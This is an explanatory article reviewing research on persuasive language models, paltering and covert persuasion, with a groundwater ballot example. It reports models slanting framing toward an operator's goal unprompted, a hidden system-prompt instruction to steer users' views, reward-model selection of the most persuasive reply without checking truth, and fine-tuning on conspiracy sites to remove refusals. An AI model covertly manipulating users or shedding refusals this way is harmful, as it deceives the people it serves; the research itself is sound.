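# Persuasive language models, disinformation and the certification of AI-generated information

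## What is the problem with a persuasive source of facts?

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on one. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred independent experts, and the number has grown since. Many of them use it to look things up. The same models can also argue for a position, and in recent experiments they have done so better than skilled people. A voter or shopper who asks a question may therefore get either an impartial summary or an argument that somebody paid for, and the two can look alike.

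A developer first trains a model on raw text, from which it learns grammar, facts and many human arguments, including those in advertising and campaign speeches. Post-training then shapes how the model answers questions, what it refuses and how agreeable it sounds. Training produces these habits by adjusting the strengths of millions or billions of connections whenever the model errs. Because nobody writes the habits down as rules in a program, an outsider cannot simply inspect the model to find out which side it favours.

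A company that builds a product on a finished model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that users usually do not see. The prompt may only ask for short, polite answers, but it may also name the conclusion the company wants users to reach. Some products also let the model browse, post, send messages or buy things. A model that can do this is called a language agent, and it can seek out voters instead of waiting for them to ask a question.

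### One ballot measure, three answers

Suppose a county is about to vote on whether to cap how much groundwater a bottling plant may pump. A resident who has not followed the debate asks a chatbot what the measure would do and whether it is a good idea. Six facts are relevant to the question. The chatbot may be a neutral assistant, the Yes campaign's bot, or a bot that the bottling company pays for. All three could use the same model with different system prompts.

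| True fact | Neutral assistant | Campaign's bot | Company's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water table has fallen three metres in ten years | In full | Opening sentence | Near the end, without the figure |
| Forty household wells ran dry last summer | In full | Second, at length | Absent |
| The plant pays less per litre than households do | In full | Third | Absent |
| The plant employs 140 people | In full | "Only 140 people" | Opening sentence |
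| The plant pays a tenth of the county's property tax | In full | Brief, without the figure | Second |
| Farms pump nine times as much, and the measure exempts them | In full | Last, in half a sentence | Third, at length |

After the first answer, the resident knows that the vote involves a trade-off between protecting a shrinking water supply and protecting a large local employer, and that the cap doesn't affect the biggest users. After the second, a Yes vote looks obvious. After the third, the measure looks like an attack on 140 jobs that would do little about the water problem. No answer contains a false statement. But a case is a motivated opinion if its author chose the facts and framing to serve an aim, even if every fact is true. Lawyers and lobbyists make such cases too, and listeners discount them because they know whom the speaker represents, whereas the resident may not know whose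 chatbot this is.

Models slant their answers in this way even when they aren't instructed to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) describes a test with much the same structure as the groundwater case. It has 160 invented scenarios in eight domains, including public policy, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Every model received the same user message under two system prompts. One asked for a concise summary of the supplied facts. The other gave the model an institutional role and named the outcome the institution wanted, such as higher enrolment, without saying how to achieve it.

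The researchers compared each pair of answers on five measures. Selection is the share of favourable facts that appear, minus the share of adverse ones. Emphasis compares how much text each side gets, ordering compares which side comes first, and specificity measures how many of the original numbers the answer keeps. For framing, a second model scored the wording of each statement +1 if it helped the institution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt. For example, describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small.

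Selection barely changed across the 12 model configurations. With the institutional goal, the answers still contained 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. Ordering shifted by 0.106 on average. Three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs, so roughly one pair per answer flipped in the institution's favour. Framing shifted by 0.202, equivalent to one statement in five changing from neutral to helpful wording, and this shift was significant for every model. The typical answer was therefore more like the campaign's bot than the company's, because it included the adverse facts but placed them lower and worded them more softly. A checker who compared the answers against a list of facts would have passed nearly all of them.

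Larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently more neutral. Legal scenarios produced almost no distortion, while media, workplace and finance scenarios produced the most. The exact figures are less reliable than their direction, because a small model, Qwen3-8B, both matched the facts and scored the framing. The figures also describe only the texts, so they don't show how many residents would vote differently after reading them.

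### Where persuasion shades into manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Much later work on AI uses the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

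They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's capacity to decide. Outcome harm depends on what happens next, and fair persuasion can cause it too. For example, sound advice about diet may lead to an eating disorder.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. A patient observer could separate the evidence from the shaming. Selective use of true facts is a harder case because the same act fits both definitions. The company's bot supplies relevant facts but misrepresents the situation by leaving out the dry wells. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language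 Statistics*, identify this practice as one where there may be "no bright line". A rule against all selection can't be the answer, since any reply has to arrange its material somehow, and even the neutral assistant had to put one fact first.

Checking a model's replies for manipulative tactics may not show how persuasive it is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in which a system prompt gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. A second model checked the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. When the prompt told Gemini to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when the prompt gave only the goal and forbade deception. The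 two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded on policy questions.

Both prompts told the model to argue for one side, but the test's eight cues do not include cherry-picking, so the company's bot could score zero.

The other common criterion for distinguishing rational persuasion from manipulation is openness, meaning that people can see how and why they changed their minds. The European Commission uses a similar criterion in its guidelines to the EU AI Act, which bans certain manipulative AI techniques. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the non-binding guidelines followed two days later, according to *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that the guidelines treat an appeal to reason and emotion as lawful persuasion if it "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning".

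The EU AI Act's ban probably wouldn't cover a campaign bot that is openly identified as one. It might cover a company bot presented as a neutral guide, but only if the bot also caused significant harm or was likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists financial, physical and psychological harms, drawing on the guidelines. An ill-informed vote on groundwater doesn't easily fit any of these.

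The terms "disinformation" and "misinformation" do not clearly cover the company's answer either. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive; misinformation is the same without the intent. The company's answer is arguably disinformation because it is misleading, but a fact-checker checking it sentence by sentence will find nothing to correct. The usual name for this tactic is paltering, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' indifference to truth, defines as "presenting literally true statements intended to mislead".

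Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, describe the gap as one between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. In one experiment they told the model GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories with accurate claims only. Belief in the theories still rose, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, against 12 without the restriction. (About 6% of the claims were false all the same, so this was not paltering in its pure form.)

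The smaller effect is limited good news. Most conspiracy theories are false, so accurate evidence tends to hinder anyone who argues for them, and in about 15% of the restricted conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all. But whether to cap a bottling plant's pumping depends partly on what residents value, and there is plenty of accurate material for either side.

### Where the worry came from

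Concern about persuasive language models began with propaganda. In October 2021, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together 30 experts to discuss influence operations, meaning covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023), the report that followed, grouped the expected changes into actors, behaviour and content. Cheap text would attract more propagandists and favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Campaigns would grow, and might use chatbots to persuade people individually. Foreign operators would write more convincingly in languages they barely knew. Campaigns would also be harder to detect, because investigators had often caught them by their copied-and-pasted text, and a model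 can word every message differently.

Goldstein and colleagues grouped possible defences by what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that believes it. Their suggestions included models more sensitive to fact, limits on access, proof that the person posting is human, provenance standards and media literacy campaigns. They found "no silver bullet" among them and expected that several would have to be combined.

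That analysis mostly concerned text sent to people who hadn't asked for it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) paid more attention to conversations between users and machines they trust. It counted any case in which an AI system changes its users' beliefs as AI persuasion, deliberately leaving intent out of the definition. One of its cases was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, which nobody at Google had planned. It also imagined a companion chatbot that recommends a restaurant because the restaurant has paid for the mention, and another that casts doubt on a candidate while discussing a televised debate. The groundwater bots closely resemble these examples.

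Burtell and Woodside examined four responses and judged none of them airtight:

- **Prohibition.** Almost anything can persuade, so a ban would either sweep up much of AI or leave large loopholes, and a national ban would do little against operators abroad.
- **Identifying AI agents.** Systems could disclose what they are, or developers could put a hidden signature in the text. People who know that they are talking to a machine can still fall for its arguments.
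- **Truthful AI.** A system is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if its statements match what it believes. A broad standard would also forbid misleading uses of true statements. They thought it more desirable than a narrow ban on avoidable falsehoods, and less feasible.
- **Legal remedies.** Liability and advertising law already restrain people. But US regulators tolerate "puffery", such as a boast that a product is the best ever, presumably because customers recognise it from an advertiser. They may not recognise it from an assistant they trust.

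Anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it without following the rules that apply to its developer, which weakens most of these measures. The paper's examples are dated, but disclosure laws, truthfulness tests and advertising rules still fall under the categories in its headings.

### What a certificate could attest

Certification is an assessment, usually before release, that a system or its output meets a stated standard. Adjudication is a ruling, after a statement has been made and challenged, on whether it violated a standard. Both need a standard, which for the groundwater answer could concern where it came from, how it was produced or whether it is true.

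Most existing schemes either record provenance, which is where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, or rely on a watermark, a hidden pattern that a matching detector can find. A mark that means "AI-generated" would appear on all three answers, so it would not help the resident choose between them. Knowing who wrote the system prompt and who paid for it would help, but a record of which model produced the text might not include either.

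A certificate of process would record who reviewed the answer and how. An editor might have checked each statement against county records, or the two campaigns might have agreed on a list of facts that any fair summary must contain. But a chatbot writes a new answer for every user, so nobody can review them all in advance. The reviewer would instead have to examine the system, for example by comparing its answers to the same questions with and without the operator's instructions, as Giannouris and colleagues did. The findings would apply only until the operator changed those instructions.

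A certifier that checked each statement separately would certify all three answers as true. To distinguish between them, it would have to judge the impression each answer leaves as a whole. It would then have to decide whether a fair summary should include the exemption for farms, and how near the top. The two campaigns would dispute that decision for much the same reasons they dispute the measure.

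## How persuasive are language models, in experiments and outside them?

The company's answer about the groundwater measure matters only if it changes how residents vote. Comparing texts, as *JANUS* does, can't show whether it does, so researchers have run experiments on people. Their results seem to conflict. In paid online studies, talking to a language model for about 15 minutes changed people's political opinions more than a conversation with a champion debater did. In an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against its users' views hardly changed them. Much of the disagreement about persuasive AI is over which of these situations is closer to ordinary life.

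### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know how much the company's bot reduces support for the pumping cap. They ask several hundred residents to rate their support from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to talk to either the company's bot or a chatbot that discusses gardening, and everyone rates the cap again. If average support falls from 55 to 45 among those who talked to the company's bot, and from 55 to 53 among those who talked about gardening, the effect is 8 points.

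The gardeners are the control group. Their answers show how much other things changed people's responses, such as that day's news or answering the same question twice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. Without it, the people who talked to the bot might be the ones who already tended to agree with it.

Studies report effects in different units, so their headline numbers are easy to misread. Some give points on a 0–100 attitude scale, as in the example. Others give the change in the share of supporters, in percentage points. Many use the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 64% of it, while an effect of 0.034 moves them ahead of about 51%.

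The same change in opinion can look small or large depending on the unit. In the field experiment described below, a single open attempt at persuasion moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. On one of the survey's questions, recoded as a yes-or-no vote, the change was 21 percentage points. This figure is larger probably because many people were close to the dividing line, and a moderate change of attitude took them across it.

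Researchers usually also report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, they can't rule out that there was no effect.

### Language models against skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the persuasiveness of language models with that of people who have a record of persuading others. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, or the University of Oxford. They ran four preregistered experiments (with plans filed before data collection), with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

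In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on UK policy and then chatted with either a human or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A typical attempt at persuasion lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. The human persuaders had some advantages. The debaters voted on which ten positions they could argue best, and the models had to argue the same ones. The four best performers in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

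| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans | Further effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics, a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
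| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Effects are measured in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to the control group. The tournament began with 1,154 people and took three weeks, and the debaters included four world champions. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with about 13.9 for AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

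The coaching was meant to help the debaters catch up with the AI. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in it. Afterwards they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement.

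Restricting the AI did close the gap. Without restrictions, the models wrote 294 words per message and began almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made some models wait 92 seconds and write messages of about 55 words, those models tied with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The lead therefore seems to come from how much a model can put into a conversation, which makes it less uncanny than the headline result suggests. It is still just as useful to a campaign, which has no reason to limit its chatbot in this way.

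The format also favoured the language models. Participants could not paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, so debaters could not use prepared paragraphs. Because everyone was typing to a stranger, the result doesn't show how a model would compare with a neighbour who comes to the door or a doctor the listener already trusts.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. With the model, slightly more people donated, and those who did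 gave more. But it is easy to give away a pound you have just received, so the ratio may not hold for a monthly direct debit or a vote.

### Older models, advertisements and elections

Earlier comparisons found no such lead. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which pooled the results of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. The meta-analysis was published in 2023, so most of its experiments predate the current kind of chatbot.

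A later meta-analysis pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and again found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that the results varied widely. Most of the variation depended on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a current model is in a live conversation, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But it is a reason not to assume that any text from any AI system is unusually persuasive.

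A campaign would judge language models against whatever it would otherwise spend its money on, which is often advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. On whether immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for in-state college tuition, a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with the models raised it by 20.3 points. On the other topic, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the advertisement's effect by adjusting a figure from an earlier study. Their estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

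The comparison between the chatbot and the advertisement is useful but uneven, because participants spent longer with the chatbot's argument. A typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. Outside a survey, that length could be a disadvantage, because people may watch a 30-second video to the end but close a chat window.

The models also differed in how persuasive they were. In the second experiment, from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side on average, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, after subtracting the change in the control group. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish between models with adjacent scores, though the order was the same on both topics. All four models have since had successors. The models almost never declined to persuade, and only one conversation in the second experiment became a discussion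 of both sides.

Chatbots have a harder time changing people's views of candidates than their views of policies. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The 2,306 American participants rated the candidates before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue, puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The chatbots won over opponents more than they strengthened existing support. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

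The researchers found similar patterns before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. In Massachusetts, the researchers tested the chatbots on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect reached double digits. Most people had heard a great deal about Trump before they talked to the chatbot, but probably much less about psychedelics policy. A local vote on a bottling plant looks more like the psychedelics measure.

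Even a shift of 2 or 3 points is large by the standards of politics. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the experiment measured how participants rated their preferences, not how they voted. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This evidently didn't prevent the effect, although the participants had agreed to hear the argument.

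### How long the effects last

A campaign needs a change of opinion to last until polling day. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the candidate experiment remained after a month, which would leave between two thirds of a point and one point.

In a longer follow-up in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the three policy experiments to rate the same positions again. Of these, 2,782 did so, most of them about ten months after their conversation. In this group, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations when participants received a second £1 about four and a half months after the first.

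These figures help answer a common objection to survey experiments, that participants guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. Participants have little reason to keep doing this ten months later. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but the result held when they adjusted for which participants had returned.

The decay means that most of a conversation's effect is temporary. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last few days before a vote, or repeat them. Studies of single conversations can't show whether repetition would produce a lasting change or just irritate people.

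### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated exposure in conditions closer to everyday use. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks so that they would come to know and trust it. Those who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences.

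The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans hold firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or AI.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
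| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly told to argue against the user's view on basic income | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argues against the user's view on basic income |

The hidden instruction in the system prompt was to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as taxes or automation, then mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. The model was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose.

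After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with an interval from just below zero to 0.069. When the researchers recoded a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, this came to 1 percentage point. A single open conversation on the same topic moved people from the same population by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Measured in standard deviations, the effect was about ten times as large when the researchers supplied the conversation.

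Much of the difference comes from exposure. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

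Low exposure doesn't fully explain why the stealth conversations persuaded people less than the open one. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on people who heard the argument because of the instruction, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments, but they didn't change their minds more. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

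The comparison is also a little unfair to the stealth method, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, when effects peak, whereas a stealth mention might have been weeks old. Among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This suggests that the true gap is smaller than tenfold, although the researchers added this analysis afterwards and people with recent openings may differ from others.

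#### The case closest to the groundwater question

Unlike the stealth group, the resident in the groundwater example asks about the measure herself, and the whole answer is slanted. No one tells her that the chatbot is arguing for a side, so her position also differs from the open group's.

In a smaller test during the four-week settling-in period, the same team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant was instructed to give a random half of them a favourable view of social media and the rest a balanced account of its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The immediate effect was about half that of the open conversation on basic income and five times that of the eight weeks of passing mentions. This is one result on one topic, and the researchers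 told people what to discuss. Still, it suggests that a slanted answer can shift opinions when a person brings up the subject, even if inserting the subject into other conversations has little effect.

How often people bring up elections therefore matters. By the team's count, 0.74% of conversations on their platform during the experiment concerned the 2026 midterm elections. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large. The conversations about elections probably come disproportionately from people who follow politics closely, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

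#### What a determined company might do differently

Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier. People's views on basic income are easy to change, and the researchers paid for frequent use. Persuasion was harder because the instruction was deliberately mild, nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

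A company could be more forceful, but its users might notice. Even with the mild version, people rated the assistant 0.128 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them and were slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but that may be because they were paid. In the open conversation, people saw the persuasive intent much more clearly and changed their minds anyway. Being noticed therefore seems to put the company's business at risk more than it protects users who are already in the conversation.

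Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the first effect was so small. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long either effect on basic income lasted.

### Why large effects may not appear outside experiments

The field experiment supports an argument that several sceptics had already made. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli makes a similar point in the subtitle of an essay, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Researchers pay participants in survey experiments to listen, whereas a campaign has to compete for attention with work, family and everything else on a phone.

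The cost of reaching people also limits how much cheaper AI makes persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) counted both reaching and convincing a voter in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, an earlier study that shares authors with the comparison of frontier models. Simon gives their estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, against $100 with ordinary campaign methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the text. The estimates come from an older model that was no more persuasive than an advertisement. A more persuasive model should lower the cost per persuaded voter if people are equally willing to talk to it.

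In all of the experiments above, only one side made its case. In an election, the Yes campaign's bot would face the bottling company's bot, along with leaflets, newspapers and neighbours. If both sides have equally good models, some of their effects should cancel out. A rival campaign may also weaken a chatbot by convincing voters that it is partisan, without refuting anything it has told them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

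Tadepalli also argues that if these models were as persuasive in the world as they are in the laboratory, the results should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such results. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, also concludes that the models' lead over professionals probably doesn't extend beyond the laboratory, but stresses that current measures of persuasive ability are poor.

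The absence of observed effects is good evidence against very large effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones. If chatbots were moving a fifth of the electorate, as the open conversation moved people on basic income, pollsters would probably notice. Small effects are harder to see because an election has no control group and anyone running a covert operation has a reason to hide it. Even in the field experiment, with random assignment and 2,566 people answering the final survey, the estimated change of 1 percentage point had an interval from −1.6 to +3.7. Detecting a change of that size reliably would take more than ten times as many people, and it can't be done from an election result alone.

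Velez and colleagues reply that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could catch it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This should work for a public assistant that gives everyone similar answers. It would be harder with a bot that sends private messages to selected voters, because an auditor might never receive those messages.

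Small effects can still decide close votes, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that a chatbot moves 1 in 100 of its users from No to Yes on the groundwater measure. If every voter used it, a Yes vote of 49.5% would become 50.5%, and the measure would pass. If only one voter in five used it, the Yes vote would rise by 0.2 points, which in a county with 50,000 voters means 100 people switching. The chatbot would then change the outcome only if the measure had been within 0.2 points of passing. The danger is greatest where one company's assistant has a large share of users and the vote is already close.

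The sceptics' argument about attention is the strongest of the three because it has experimental support, but it depends on how people use AI now. Velez and colleagues tested an assistant that waited for users to start the conversation. A language agent could start conversations, remember each person, and contact them again the day before a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Such systems would have to get past spam filters and checks on senders, and people could ignore them as they ignore other political texts.

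Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion. By that definition, survey experiments don't test some of the most important persuasive abilities, because the researchers provide the listener. The field experiment does test whether the assistant can reach people, but the assistant was not allowed to bring up basic income without an opening. None of these studies tested an agent that was free to find its own audience, so we can't infer much about what such an agent could do from the weak result for hidden persuasion in an assistant.

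## What makes a model persuasive, and what happens to accuracy?

The most detailed evidence on what makes a model persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The team varied the models' size, training, instructions and knowledge of the listener. They measured how each change affected persuasion and checked whether the models' claims were true. Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

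### Four levers and their effects

In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants read a 200-word argument instead. As in the later contests, effects are in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than an argument it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more.

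| Lever | What the researchers compared | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten times the training computation, with the same post-training | +1.8 points | Higher |
| Personalisation | With and without data about the listener | +0.4 | No figure |
| Prompting | An instruction to use facts and evidence against a bare instruction to persuade | +2.3 | Down 10 to 16 points in the most persuasive models |
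| Post-training: imitation | Open models before and after training on successful conversations | +0.3 (may be zero) | +4.9 |
| Post-training: reward model | Open models with and without a second model choosing their replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Post-training: by the developer | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same basic training in conversation. The larger ones were more persuasive. Among models that companies had finished training with their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was slightly larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

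Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. The models received the person's initial rating and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, education, party and other details. No version increased persuasion by more than one point. But even models without this information could respond to what the person wrote during the chat. The result therefore measures the added effect of data collected beforehand, and doesn't show that tailoring an argument is useless.

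To test prompting, the researchers wrote eight sets of instructions. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and others described techniques from research on campaigning. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a 27% increase. Two well-known techniques did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

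#### Training a model to persuade

The team also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment produced no detectable gain in persuasiveness.

The more successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. Suppose the bottling company's bot is talking to the resident from the groundwater example, and she writes that her neighbour's well has run dry. The bot drafts twelve replies, which might include an expression of sympathy, a statistic about farms and a warning about the county's budget. The reward model predicts how much each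 draft would change her opinion, and the bot sends the one with the highest score, without any check on whether it is true. The bot repeats this at every turn.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, went from a persuasive effect of about 6 points to about 9 when a reward model chose its replies. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference. A small campaign group could therefore get much of the effect without a frontier model, but it would need a large set of past conversations with measured results.

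Imitation did better in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), which took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refuses fewer requests and trained it in three stages. The model first learned from conspiracy websites, which overcame its remaining refusals, and then from a collection of persuasive arguments. Finally, it learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had persuaded readers more. In the experiment, 835 Americans read personalised texts on ten political questions. Training on the persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage alone, while training on pairs added only 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero.

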